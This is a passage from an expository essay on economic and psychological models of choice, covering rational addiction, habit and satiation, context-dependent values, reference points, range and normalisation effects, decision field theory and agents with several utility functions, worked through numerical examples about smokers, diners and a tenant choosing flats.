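In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy developed the heroin case into a full theory, in which rationality means following a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. The blog post *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015) gives utility in each period as u(c, S, y), where c is the addictive good, S the stock of "addictive capital" and y an ordinary good. The economist Makris describes the theory as a nonlinear model of habit formation, in which past consumption raises the value of future consumption.

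If this effect is strong enough, some steady levels of consumption are unstable. Suppose that smoking ten cigarettes a day maintains the stock at which ten a day is the best choice. After a stressful week at twelve, the stock is higher and the best choice is thirteen, then fifteen, and consumption keeps rising until the smoker has a heavy habit. After a week at eight, the stock is lower and consumption falls until the smoker gives up. Two people with the same utility function can end up as a chain smoker and a non-smoker because of a small difference early on. The theory also implies that people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey" and that addicts often go on binges. According to *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, addicts respond more to permanent price changes than to temporary ones. Someone who expects cigarettes to stay expensive has a reason to run down the stock that makes her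 want them.

A more distinctive prediction is that an announced tax should reduce smoking before it comes into force. A smoker who knows cigarettes will cost twice as much next year has more reason to avoid craving them then, so she should start to cut down now. A smoker who ignored the future would not cut down until the price rose.

But many addicts don't seem to have a consistent plan. They say they want to stop, and some throw away their cigarettes in the evening and buy more the next morning. Someone carrying out her best plan would have no reason to put cigarettes out of her own reach. Makris has a different worry, that the theory assumes people fully know how addictive a good is for them, when often they don't. Stigler and Becker had followed that assumption to the conclusion that a user who accurately foresaw the harm from heroin and took it anyway would be worse off if someone stopped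 him. This follows if his choices maximise his utility, which is doubtful for addicts.

### Satiation

In a satiation model, the stock is what remains of recent consumption, and the agent starts each period partway up the utility curve. With square-root utility and a stock of y, consuming c more is worth √(y + c) − √y. Nine units are therefore worth 3 to someone with no stock, but only √25 − √16 = 1 to someone with a stock of 16, who starts on a flatter part of the same curve.

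The stock fades with time. If it halves each period and she consumes nothing, it falls from 16 to 8, then 4, then 2. At those three lower levels, nine units are worth 1.29, 1.61 and 1.90.

Although habit and satiation both reduce enjoyment, they have opposite effects on the value of one more unit:

| | Utility of consumption | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units, no habit | 2.24 | 0.21 |
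| 5 units, habit of 8.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 9 units, no satiation | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 9 units, satiation stock of 16 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The same holds for any concave utility function. Subtracting a habit moves the agent left along the curve, where it is steeper, and adding a satiation stock moves her right, where it is flatter. People may report enjoying something less in either case, but we can, at least in principle, tell the two apart by how much they would pay for another unit.

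Satiation also removes an oddity of the discounted utility model. Suppose the utility of a period is the square root of the number of slices of cake, and δ is 1. Two slices at once are worth 1.41, but one slice now and another in the next period are worth 2, even if the next period begins five seconds later. With a satiation stock that has had no time to fade, the second slice adds only √2 − √1, so the total is 1.41 in both cases. Baucells and Sarin call this property local substitution and note that a model with habits alone doesn't have it either.

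### Habit and satiation together

Baucells and Sarin combine the two stocks in one formula. If r is the habit and y the satiation stock, consuming x has a utility of

v(y + x − r) − v(y).

Unlike the example above, this model subtracts the whole habit. After each period, the habit moves a fraction α of the way towards x, and the satiation stock becomes γ(y + x − r). If α and γ are zero and both stocks start at zero, the model reduces to discounted utility.

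Only consumption above the habit adds to satiation, so someone with a strong habit can consume a great deal without getting tired of it. A person who is used to classical music may listen all day, while a newcomer has had enough after an hour. Satiation also tends to develop faster than habit. People want variety in their dinners over a week, but they get used to better restaurants over years. Baucells and Sarin think that some goods, such as food, sleep and time with friends, produce very little habit and so keep giving pleasure throughout life, as long as people don't have too much of them at once.

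If someone consumes the same amount every period, her willingness to pay for a unit can first fall and then rise. A new operagoer is soon satiated, which lowers her willingness to pay, but later she has a habit and would miss the opera if she had to give it up, which raises it again. A model with only one of these effects would not produce both the fall and the rise.

The rule that habit raises the value of another unit depends on v being concave. Baucells and Sarin mostly use an S-shaped v, steepest at the habitual level and flatter in both directions, from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. With no satiation, willingness to pay for one unit is 1 without a habit and 2.45 with a habit of 0.75, but only 1.16 with a habit of 1.5, because even a whole unit then leaves the person well below what she is used to. Baucells and Sarin compare this to hunger, which makes people want food more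 up to a point, though people may lose their appetite after a very long fast.

A diner who takes both stocks into account does better than one who chooses the best meal each evening. In one of their examples, she picks one of two cuisines, A or B, on each of ten evenings. She likes A twice as much as B, but A produces some habit and satiation, while B produces neither. A is the better meal every evening, so a diner who looks only at tonight has it ten times, for a total utility of 3.91. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 87 are better. The best alternates between the two for six evenings, starting with A, then has A for the last four, for a total of 4.16. Choosing B on the second evening gives her a utility of 0.29 instead of 0.42, but raises the utility of A on the third evening from 0.39 to 0.54.

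With three equally good cuisines, the best plan depends on how quickly habits form. If α is 0.01 or less, she should rotate through all three. If it is 0.05, she should alternate between two and never try the third, because she would then miss it whenever she had something else. At 0.1 or above, she should choose any one and have it every night, so people with identical utility functions can develop different favourites by chance. This gives some support to Stigler and Becker, since an observer who met these people late in life would probably say their tastes differed.

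All these plans assume that people can predict their own habits and satiation. Baucells and Sarin also model a hungry shopper who buys for ten days at once and spends 100 on two goods, only one of which causes satiation. With accurate foresight, she spends 25 on the satiating good. If she assumes she will always be as hungry as she is now, she spends 50 on it. She then expects a utility of 22.4 but gets 17.0, when she could have had 18.2. Her purchases maximise her predicted utility, so someone inferring her utility function from them would conclude that she doesn't get satiated.

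### When variety is the best plan

In *A Taste for Variety*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Karos and Lehrer (2024) ask what someone should do if this kind of choice goes on for ever. In their model, the stock is how often the agent has chosen each action. If she has chosen an action with basic payoff u in a share φ of past periods, its payoff is now (1 − γφ)u, where γ is greater than 0 and at most 1 and measures how quickly she tires of things.

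Take two actions with basic payoffs of 1 and 10, and let γ be 1. A greedy agent, who always picks what pays most now, overuses the better action until it is no better than the other. She ends up choosing it 10 times out of 11, and her average payoff is 10/11, or about 0.91. Now suppose that she chooses the better action in a fixed share x of periods. It pays 10(1 − x) each time, and the other action, which she chooses in a share 1 − x of periods, pays x each time. The average is

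10x(1 − x) + x(1 − x) = 11x(1 − x),

which is highest when x is one half. By simply alternating, she gets 2.75, three times as much as the greedy agent, although one of the actions is ten times worse than the other when both are fresh. With weaker fatigue, the best mix contains more of the better action, and if γ is 0.45 or below she should never choose the other one.

Whether a fixed mix is the best strategy depends on how we evaluate an endless series of payoffs. The agent's average payoff up to each date may keep rising and falling forever. If we judge a strategy by the lowest level to which this average keeps returning, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that no strategy beats the best fixed mix, so periodic consumption is optimal. If we judge it by the highest such level, the agent can do better with longer and longer blocks of a single action, each as long as the whole history before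 it. During a long run of the worse action, she recovers from her fatigue with the better one. With the same two actions, her average then swings between about 1.85 and 3.23. A real person would hardly choose a plan by its highest averages. With ordinary discounting, no plan does more than slightly better than the periodic one if the agent is patient enough and her memory of past choices fades slowly enough.

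In the basic version of the model, only overall shares matter, so switching every night and switching every thousand nights give the same long-run average. This is implausible, because most people would expect to be bored by the second month without a switch. Timing matters if the stock of past consumption fades, as in Baucells and Sarin's model. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also let the past fade in the discounted version of the model.

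### What the axioms rule out

The obvious objection to all these models is that nobody has observed a habit stock. If an economist can choose its size, how fast it changes and what effect it has after looking at the data, a good fit may be very weak evidence for the model. One way to answer the objection is to state what the model implies for choices without mentioning the stock.

Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, did this for linear habits like the one in the first example. "Intrinsic" means that the habit comes from the person's own consumption and not from what her neighbours have. Put in words, the main axioms are these:

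1. The person is dynamically consistent, so when the time comes she still wants to carry out the plan that she chose earlier.
2. One can compensate her for a habit. For any two pasts, there is a stream of additional consumption which, if added to every plan she could choose, makes her rank the plans after the richer past exactly as she would have ranked them after the poorer one.
3. Once one has compensated for habits, later consumption that is common to both plans doesn't affect her choice between them. *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* calls this compensated separability.

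A further axiom, gains monotonicity, is the basis on which Rozen derives monotonicity properties of the utility of a single period.

The compensation axiom is the most informative, and the earlier formula shows how it works. A frugal year would leave the same woman with a habit of 0, and a luxurious year would leave her with a habit of 8. After the luxurious year, she needs 4 extra units in the first period to feel the same as she would after the frugal one. Her habits in the two cases then differ by 6 in the next period, so she needs 3 extra units, then 2.25, then about 1.69. Each supplement is three quarters of the one before. Rozen describes this as weaning her from her habit. The supplements are the same whichever plan she follows.

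An experimenter can therefore infer the supplements from some of her choices and test them against others, without measuring the habit. If, with the supplements, she prefers a steady income to a rising one after the luxurious year, but prefers the rising one after the frugal year, those supplements are wrong. If no single stream of supplements makes all her choices after the luxurious year match those after the frugal year, no linear habit of any strength or speed can explain them.

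Rozen also distinguishes habits that respond to weaning from persistent ones. If felt consumption were c − h instead of c − 0.5h, the woman would need 8 additional units in the first period. Those units would keep her habit 8 units higher, so she would need 8 additional units in every later period too.

Baucells and Sarin had suggested looking for axioms for their combined model as well. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models*, by He, Dyer and Butler, provides a condition called shifted difference independence, which covers a general class of models with habit, satiation or both. A more general class rules out less, however. Habit and satiation change the value of another unit in opposite directions, so a model with both can fit either a rise or a fall in willingness to pay unless the modeller fixes the speeds of the two effects in advance.

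The axioms are also hard to test in practice. Nobody can live through a frugal year and a luxurious year at the same time, so an experimenter has to compare different people, or the same person at different ages, and assume that the underlying utility function is the same. The axioms also concern choices between long streams of consumption, which people rarely make explicitly. Still, they leave much less room to fit arbitrary choices with a habit stock than with the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent picked.

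These models are also strict enough to show what a memory of past consumption can't explain. The man who switched from pie to brownies when he heard about the crème caramel had the same habits and satiation before and after the waiter spoke. A utility function that changes only with habits and satiation would therefore rank pie and brownies the same way both times.

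## Values that depend on the other options or on a reference point

Habits can't explain why the man switched from pie to brownies, so the explanation has to lie in the choice he faced at that moment. One response is to make an option's value depend on the context. This value is written U(x, C), where x is the option and C is the context. The agent still picks the option with the highest value, but the values can change whenever C does.

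The context may be a reference point, a remembered norm or the rest of the menu. The computer scientists Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier use the rest of the menu in *Learning Choice Functions* (2019). They call a choice function context-dependent if the agent picks x but not y from one menu and y but not x from another, when both menus contain x and y. Their earlier *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) gives a small example of how U(x, C) can produce this. Each option's score is the average support it gets from the other options on the menu. Option a gets 0.7 from b, 0.5 from c and 0.1 from d. Option b gets 0.2 from a, 0.8 from c and 0.9 from d. When c is the third option, a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.5. When d is the third option, a scores 0.4 and b scores 0.55, so b now ranks above a.

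In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater claim that no such function can exist. They argue that x and its context together are just a set of possibilities, and that a fixed assignment of numbers to one set can't rank x both above and below y. But they don't distinguish the option being valued from the others in the set, and the numbers above are a counterexample.

The more serious objection is that U(x, C) can fit anything. Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that if an option's score may depend in any way on the rest of the menu, some U reproduces any rule for ranking the options on every menu. With ten desserts, each dessert has 511 possible sets of companions, so the modeller has 5,110 numbers to choose. This is as uninformative as adding the menu to the outcome. If support comes only from one dessert at a time, as in the example, 90 numbers have to account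 for the rankings on all 1,013 menus of two or more desserts. The modeller could then estimate those numbers from short menus and use them to predict choices from long ones. The usefulness of such a model therefore depends on how it restricts what C may contain and how C may affect the scores.

### Reference points

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. In 2006 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a version in which people also care about the outcome itself, and the reference point is what they recently expected to get.

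Suppose a tenant scores flats for quietness and light. A quiet flat scores (6, 2) and a bright flat scores (2, 6). Her reference point is the flat she lives in now. To value a flat, she adds its two scores, adds one for every point by which it exceeds her reference point, and subtracts two for every point by which it falls short. If she lives in the quiet flat, it is worth 8 to her and the bright flat is worth 8 + 4 − 8 = 4, so she stays. If she lived in the bright flat, she would stay there for the same reason. If she lived in a third flat that scored (2, 2) and had the same two flats to choose from, each would be worth 12 and she would be indifferent between them.

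The reference point can change with experience, so this model applies to familiar goods as well as to menus. When the tenant moves from the (2, 2) flat to the quiet one, she first experiences a gain of 4 points. Once she is used to the quiet, it no longer feels like a gain, but going back would be a loss of 4 points that counts double. Adding a habit stock specifies how fast the reference point follows her experience, which prospect theory does not.

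Kőszegi and Rabin restrict the reference point by requiring expectations to be correct. People can expect only a choice that they would make if they expected it. The tenant can expect to take the quiet flat, because with that expectation she prefers it by 8 to 4, and she can also expect to take the bright one. When several expectations meet this requirement, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people settle on the one that gives them the most utility.

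With a fixed reference point, the tenant has an ordinary utility function and satisfies contraction consistency. Other flats can come on and off the market without changing her choice between the quiet flat and the bright one, unless they move her reference point. Suppose a dark flat that scores (6, 1) becomes available. The quiet flat dominates it, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and better on one. The dark flat can't be her reference point in the version where that is her current home, because she doesn't live there. Nor can she correctly expect to take it, because if she did expect to, the quiet flat would be worth 9 to her and the dark one only 7, so she would choose the quiet flat. Adding a dominated flat therefore changes nothing in either version. Experimenters add dominated options, called "decoys", to menus to try to sway people's choices. If a decoy does sway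 people, loss aversion around such a reference point isn't the reason.

### Salience and remembered norms

The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer assume that people notice what is unusual and give it more weight in their decisions. Someone considering a lottery takes the risk if the possible gain stands out and declines if the possible loss does. For ordinary goods, an attribute stands out if it is far from a norm. In their earlier models, the norm is the average of the options under consideration. In a model from 2020, it comes from memories of similar situations, which the present one brings to mind.

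In a simple version, a traveller usually pays €1 for a bottle of water that is worth €3 to her. At an airport she is thirstier and values it at €5, but it costs €4. An attribute's salience is its distance from the norm divided by the sum of the two, so the price has a salience of 3/5, or 0.6, and the benefit has a salience of 2/8, or 0.25. Because the price stands out, she gives the benefit only half its normal weight. That makes it worth €2.50, less than the €4 price, so she doesn't buy the water. After several more trips, the thirst and prices she remembers from airports become her norms there. Neither attribute stands out, so both get their full weight, and she buys the water because its €5 benefit exceeds its €4 price.

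The bottle, the price and the alternatives are the same on every trip, and only her memory has changed. Her memory differs from a habit stock, which is a single running number that applies wherever she is. If a shop near her home charged €4 for water, she would recall its usual prices and be as shocked as before.

When the norm is the menu average, adding an option that is exactly average on every attribute doesn't change any of the weights, so it can't change how the other options rank. This version also doesn't include a built-in preference for middle options. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) reports that Bordalo and his colleagues noted this themselves. In the memory version, two situations that bring the same norm to mind must have the same effect. To apply it, the modeller needs evidence of what people remember that is independent of what they buy.

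### Weights that depend on the range

A difference can look small next to a bigger one. An extra $5,000 a year seems like a lot when all the jobs on offer pay between $108,000 and $113,000, but much less when they pay between $68,000 and $153,000. Bushong and colleagues propose that people give an attribute less weight when it varies more across the available options.

The simplest way to model this is to divide each attribute by its range, which is the difference between its highest and lowest values on the menu. The quiet flat and the bright flat differ by 4 points on both attributes, so they tie. If we add the dark flat, they no longer do:

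| Flat (quietness, light) | Score with two flats | Score with three flats |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet (6, 2) | 6/4 + 2/4 = 2.0 | 6/4 + 2/5 = 1.9 |
| Bright (2, 6) | 2/4 + 6/4 = 2.0 | 2/4 + 6/5 = 1.7 |
| Dark (6, 1) | – | 6/4 + 1/5 = 1.7 |

Adding the dark flat, which the tenant does not want, widens the range of light from 4 points to 5 and leaves the range of quietness unchanged. Each point of light now counts for less, which lowers the bright flat's value most, so she chooses the quiet one.

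Plain division goes too far, though. If one flat is quieter by 4 points and the other is lighter by half a point, each has an advantage equal to the whole range of an attribute, and plain division makes them tie. Bushong and colleagues therefore use

U(x, C) = w(Δ₁)u₁(x) + w(Δ₂)u₂(x) + …

where u₁(x) is the utility that x gives on the first attribute, Δ₁ is the range of that utility in C, and w is the weight. They require w(Δ) to fall as the range grows, but w(Δ) × Δ to rise, so that an advantage of 4 points still beats an advantage of half a point. Plain division makes w(Δ) × Δ equal to 1 whatever the range, so it is a limiting case that their second condition excludes. One formula that meets both conditions is w = (1 − ρ) + ρ/(Δ + ξ). With ρ at 0.5 and ξ at 1, a range of 4 gives a weight of 0.6 and a range of 5 gives about 0.583. The quiet flat still wins when the dark one is available,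 but only by 4.77 to 4.70.

The same formula limits what a decoy can do. Suppose the bright flat scored (2, 7). The quiet flat would be 4 points quieter, which is worth at most 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, because the range of quietness is at least 4 whenever both flats are on the menu. It would also be 5 points darker, which lowers its relative value by at least 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, because the weight on light never falls below 0.5. So no third flat, however dark, can make the tenant choose the quiet one. With plain division, the weight on light could shrink almost to zero, and a dark enough decoy would change the tenant's choice.

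Adding a third flat that scores (4, 3) changes nothing, because it lies inside both ranges. A flat that scores (4, 4) has no effect either. It ties with the quiet flat and the bright flat, even when all three are on offer. If people reliably prefer such a compromise, the range model doesn't explain why.

The model allows cycles even without a decoy. Take three flats that differ from a basic one by (2, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) on three attributes. When they are compared in pairs, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third. But the first beats the third, by about 2.67 to 2.40 with the same formula, because its two small advantages each have a narrow range and so a high weight. The same weighting therefore produces both intransitive choices between pairs and reversals on longer menus.

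Risk can also widen a range. Bushong and colleagues consider a worker whose other income is uncertain. Suppose a job pays 10 and takes effort equivalent to losing 9.5. If she has no other income, the weighted pay is 5.45 and the weighted effort 5.20, so she works. If a separate gamble will add 20 to her income or take 20 away, with equal chances, the range of money grows from 10 to 30 under their rule for lotteries. The weighted pay then falls to 5.16, below the weighted effort, so she stays at home. The gamble has the same result whether or not she works, so someone who maximised expected income minus effort would ignore it.

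Kőszegi and the economist Adam Szeidl made the opposite assumption in 2013. In their model of focusing, a wide range draws attention to an attribute, so people give it more weight. If the weight were simply the range, adding the dark flat would give the quiet flat 34 and the bright one 38. Bushong and colleagues think that both forces are real and that focusing may matter more when options have many attributes. That may be so, but although each model alone rules out the result that the other predicts, someone free to choose between them after seeing the data could explain either result.

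The context is the set of options the person has in mind, which is usually but not always the menu. Bushong and colleagues imagine a day labourer who joins a queue for work, hoping for a job that pays $155, and is offered one for $105. If she must answer quickly, she probably still has the $155 in mind, so the range still includes it. If she has waited in the queue for hours, it is less clear whether she still compares the offer with jobs she passed up in the morning. Experience can therefore move the range, but the model has no rule for when old options drop out, and its creators leave this to the analyst's judgement.

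### Dividing every value by the same number

Neuroscience has a model similar to range models. Kenway Louie, Paul Glimcher and their colleagues have studied "divisive normalisation", in which the signal for each option is its value divided by a constant plus the total value of all the options. A neuron can fire only so fast, and dividing by the total lets it signal both small and large values without reaching its limit.

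Suppose two snacks are worth 10 and 8, and the constant is 2. The divisor is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20, so the signals are 0.5 and 0.4. Adding a third snack worth 5 raises the divisor to 25, and the first two signals fall to 0.4 and 0.32. Their order can't change, because every signal on the menu has the same divisor. An agent who always picks the option with the strongest signal therefore has an ordinary utility function, even though the signals change with the menu.

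The division affects choice only if the signals are noisy. Suppose each signal has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the pair, the better snack has the stronger signal about 76% of the time. Adding the third snack reduces the gap between the original two signals without reducing the noise, so the better snack's signal is stronger than the other's only about 71% of the time. People should therefore make more mistakes when the menu contains other valuable options. But if the noise is the same for every option, they should still choose the better snack more often than the worse one on every menu.

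This rules out the reversal with the flats, as long as the brain divides total values. If it divides each attribute separately, reversals become possible again, and their direction depends on how it divides. Suppose we divide each attribute by its sum across the menu. The quiet and bright flats score 1.0 each when they are alone. When the dark flat joins them, quietness sums to 14 and light to 9, so the quiet flat scores 0.65 and the bright flat 0.81. The bright flat wins, whereas the quiet flat wins when we divide by the range. Bushong and colleagues mention the neuroscience as possible support for their assumption, but it is weak support unless someone can show what the brain divides and by what.

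The context in this formula is the set of options currently available. Other researchers have found that neurons also adjust to the range of values offered recently, so a version of the model can include recent experience in the divisor. Even then, a divisor shared by all the options changes only how well people tell those options apart.

### Preferences built during deliberation

All the models so far have a definite U(x, C) as soon as C is known. In decision field theory, which Sotala offered as an alternative to utility functions, people form a preference while they think. Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, designed it for choices under uncertainty, and Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001), in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, extended it to menus of three or more options. For the tenant and the first two flats, it works like this:

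1. She has a fixed evaluation of each flat on each attribute, here (6, 2) and (2, 6).
2. At any moment she attends to one attribute. Her attention jumps between them at random, with fixed probabilities. Suppose it is on quietness 60% of the time.
3. She compares each flat with the average of the others on that attribute. A moment's attention to quietness favours the quiet flat by 6 − 2 = 4 and counts 4 against the bright one. A moment's attention to light does the reverse.
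4. She adds each comparison to a running total for each flat. The theory also allows old comparisons to fade.
5. When one total reaches a threshold, she chooses that flat. If someone imposes a deadline, she takes whichever flat is ahead when time runs out.

If the threshold is 4, her first thought decides the choice, and she takes the quiet flat 60% of the time. If it is 12, one flat has to get three thoughts ahead. Without fading, she then takes the quiet flat 77% of the time, after about eight thoughts on average. At a threshold of 20, she takes it 88% of the time, after about nineteen thoughts. Careful people are slower and more consistent than others with the same evaluations and attention. Unlike Rubinstein's rational agent, this tenant has no settled preference between the flats until she has thought about them.

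The other options affect her choice in two ways. First, flats with similar strengths become more or less appealing to her at the same time. Suppose she chooses by the first quality she thinks of, and one of the other flats is nearly identical to the quiet one. The two quiet flats then split the 60% of cases in which she thinks of quietness first. She chooses each of them 30% of the time, so the bright flat, still at 40%, becomes the one she chooses most often. Roe and colleagues describe the same pattern with cars and call it the similarity effect.

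The second way is inhibition. At each step, part of each option's running total is subtracted from the totals of options that resemble it. Suppose the dark flat joins the quiet and the bright ones, and the tenant attends equally to both attributes. On average, a thought now adds 0.25 each to the quiet and bright flats and takes 0.5 from the dark one. The dark flat's total therefore tends to be negative, and subtracting part of it raises the total of the quiet flat, which is similar. The bright flat is too different from the dark one to benefit. *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002) shows that a bad enough decoy can in this way make the option it resembles more likely to be chosen than it was without the decoy.

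Even with random attention, fading and inhibition, the theory can't fit every pattern of choices. Busemeyer and Diederich identify what each part contributes. Without inhibition between options, adding an option can never raise the probability that the agent chooses another one. The same evaluations, attention probabilities and inhibition also have to predict choices at every moment of deliberation. Inhibition works on the running totals, which normally start at zero, so the dark flat can't boost the quiet one at the tenant's first thought. The boost has to build up as the tenant thinks. If a decoy worked fully on people who had to answer at once, the theory would need a different explanation for it.

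Past experience enters the 1993 version mainly through the starting point. Someone who has favoured the quiet flat before may begin with its total above zero, which matters most when the threshold is low and she decides quickly. Her valuation of each flat doesn't change, which is what Sotala complained about in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. The 2002 survey's equations have the same limitation. Attention varies from moment to moment, but the evaluations stay fixed, so a tenant who has lived with silence for ten years still gives it a 6. A modeller could let the evaluations depend on a habit stock, but then the habit stock would explain why the value of silence fades, and decision field theory would explain only why the tenant wavers while choosing.

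### The menu as evidence about value

Another possibility is that context changes what people believe about an option without changing its value. The diner who ordered steak after seeing frog's legs on the menu was learning about the kitchen. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to cases in which people know the facts but are unsure how much they care about them. Someone may not know how much she values light in a flat, but she can easily tell that a new flat has more of it than her present one.

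Suppose that after some thought she values a new flat at €800 a month, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of €100. She knows from experience that her present flat is worth exactly €800 to her. If she can tell that the new one is better, she can rule out every value below €800, and her estimate rises to about €880. If she can tell that it is worse, her estimate falls to about €720. The result looks like a separate response to gains and losses, but she has no special feeling about either. If her standard deviation were only €10, the shifts would be only about €8, and someone who knew exactly what the new flat was worth would show no reference dependence.

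The information account explains decoys in much the same way. Adding the dark flat means there is one more option that the quiet flat clearly beats, and a person who isn't sure what light and quiet are worth may reasonably count that in the quiet flat's favour. The account also explains why people like a job that pays a bit more for slightly shorter hours. That job is better than their present one on both pay and hours, while a job with much better pay and longer hours is better on one and worse on the other.

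It doesn't always predict the same direction of effect as prospect theory, in which a better reference point makes everything else look worse. Suppose the tenant's present flat is worth €900 to her, and she can tell that the new one is better. She can rule out every value below €900, so her estimate rises to about €950, higher than when her own flat was worth €800. The better reference point raises her opinion of the new flat because being better than a €900 flat is stronger evidence of value than being better than an €800 one.

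In this account, the context comes from experience. Dean and colleagues propose that people compare an option with whatever is most informative about it, which may be what they expected, what they have now, or something similar that they remember. In Srivastava and Schrater's model, agents never learn what an option is worth in absolute terms, only which option was best among those available at the time. They estimate an option's value from their experience of similar sets of options.

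Bushong and colleagues accept that inference matters but doubt that it explains everything, since researchers have found range effects even with money, chances of winning and percentage scores, where there is little to infer. Dean and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they leave future experiments to separate the effects of information from genuine reference-dependent preferences. The two should be distinguishable in people who know exactly what they want. A tenant who has lived in both flats and knows what each is worth to her has nothing to learn from the dark one, so if she still switches when it comes on the market, something other than inference must be changing her mind.

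## Several utility functions in one agent

A tenant who wavers between a quiet flat and a bright one may have no single scale on which to compare them. Economists have therefore tried giving one agent several utility functions, such as one for quietness and one for light. In a unanimity model, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher, so some pairs of options are left unranked. In a multiple-rationale model, the agent has several complete orderings, called rationales, and the menu determines which one she uses. She always has a favourite, but it may differ from menu to menu.

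### When every function must agree

In 1962 Robert Aumann asked what remains of expected utility without completeness, the assumption that the agent can compare any two options. He showed that a function often still exists that gives a higher number to the option the agent prefers. But the function also ranks the pairs that she can't compare, so one can't recover her preferences from it. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok replaced it with a set of utility functions. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the other axioms, she considers one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

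The quiet flat scores 6 for quietness and 2 for light, and the bright flat scores 2 for quietness and 6 for light. If the tenant's two utility functions are these two scores, they rank the flats in opposite orders, so she prefers neither flat. She isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent tenant would choose the quiet flat once washing its windows raised its light score to 3. This tenant prefers the quiet flat with clean windows to the same flat with dirty ones, but she still can't rank it against the bright flat.

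The functions can be less one-sided. Suppose she is sure only that a point of light is worth at least half a point of quietness and at most two. She then needs to check only the two extremes: twice the quietness score plus the light score, and the quietness score plus twice the light score. The quiet flat gets 14 and 10, and the bright flat gets 10 and 14, so they remain unranked. A flat that scores (5, 5) gets 15 on both, so she prefers it to either of them. The closer together the functions are, the fewer pairs of flats remain unranked.

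### Attachment to what one has

When someone's preferences don't rank two options, they don't determine which one she will choose. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley suggested that people keep what they have unless something else is clearly better. Masatlioglu and Ok derived a theory of this kind from conditions on choices in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), and gave a simpler set of conditions in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). In the version with several criteria, a person who has no flat picks the flat with the highest total score. If she already has one, she first discards every flat that is worse than hers on any criterion, then picks the one with the highest total from the rest.

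A tenant therefore refuses to swap the quiet flat for the bright one, which is less quiet, or the bright flat for the quiet one, which is darker. Her two utility functions are the same in both cases. If she were new in town, she would choose the (5, 5) flat, with a total of 10, over the quiet flat, with a total of 8. Once she lives in the quiet flat, she refuses to move to the (5, 5) flat because she would lose one point of quietness.

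The loss-averse tenant, who counts each lost point double, would accept. From the quiet flat, she values the (5, 5) flat at 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 and her own at 8. Offers that combine a small loss with a large gain could therefore distinguish the two explanations, provided the modeller has fixed the criteria in advance. The unanimous tenant would also move if the two mixed functions above replaced pure quietness and pure light.

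Her present flat can also affect her choice between two others. If she lives in the dark flat, which scores (6, 1), she will move to the quiet flat but not to the bright one. If she lives in a noisy flat that scores (1, 6), she will move to the bright flat but not to the quiet one. But the dark flat doesn't affect her choice if it is only on the market. So this model doesn't explain why the man switched to brownies when he heard about the crème caramel, because he didn't already have a dessert.

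Masatlioglu and Ok assume that a status quo does not affect an agent's choice if she would leave it for any other available option. For example, someone who would otherwise be homeless should choose between jobs in Boston and San Diego as if she had no status quo. They admit that the assumption is less convincing if she has a job in New York that she would gladly leave for either, because she might still compare Boston with New York. In an experiment by Masatlioglu and Neslihan Uler, 75% to 85% of subjects satisfied the assumption, depending on the treatment.

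Unanimity can also apply to beliefs. In *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion* (2009), the agent has one utility function but considers several probability estimates, and gives up the status quo only for an option with higher expected utility under all of them. Suppose she earns €50,000 and could join a start-up that would pay €100,000 if it succeeds and €20,000 if it fails. If she cares only about expected pay and thinks the chance of success is between 30% and 60%, the offer is worth between €44,000 and €68,000, so she keeps her current job. If she already worked at the start-up, she would turn down the safe job for the same reason.

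John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, a 2019 post on LessWrong, interpreted an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents. Each has an ordinary utility function and can veto any exchange that would make things worse by its own standard. What the agent has now works as a kind of memory. Suppose the tenant starts in a flat that scores (2, 2). If the quiet flat comes on the market first, neither subagent objects to it, and later one of them vetoes the bright flat. If the bright flat comes first, she ends up there instead. Two tenants with identical utility functions can settle in different flats because of the order in which they saw the adverts. (Whether anyone could exploit such an agent is a separate question.)

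An agent that moves only when the new option is better on every criterion will hardly ever move if it has many criteria. If a new flat is equally likely to be better or worse on each criterion, and the criteria are independent, it will be better on both of two criteria one time in four, but on all of ten only one time in 1,024. A modeller can therefore explain almost any refusal by adding more criteria.

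### When the menu selects the rationale

The diner who orders steak only when the menu has frog's legs seems to have two complete preference orderings, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for those that don't. Kalai and colleagues generalise this idea. In their account, a set of orderings explains someone's choices if, on every menu, the option she picks is the best according to at least one of the orderings. They then look for the smallest such set.

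The number of orderings can differ from the number of motives. In one of their examples, a person acts as morally as possible unless that would be too bad for him, in which case he does whatever suits him best. Suppose a shopper scores coffees for ethics and for how well they suit her. The fair-trade coffee scores (9, 3), the supermarket's own brand (5, 6) and the discount coffee (2, 8). She buys the most ethical coffee unless its second score is below 4, and then she buys the one that suits her best. If the shop has only the own brand and the discount coffee, she buys the own brand. If it also has the fair-trade coffee, she buys the discount coffee, because the most ethical option now scores only 3 for suiting her. Her choices violate contraction consistency, and explaining them takes two rationales.

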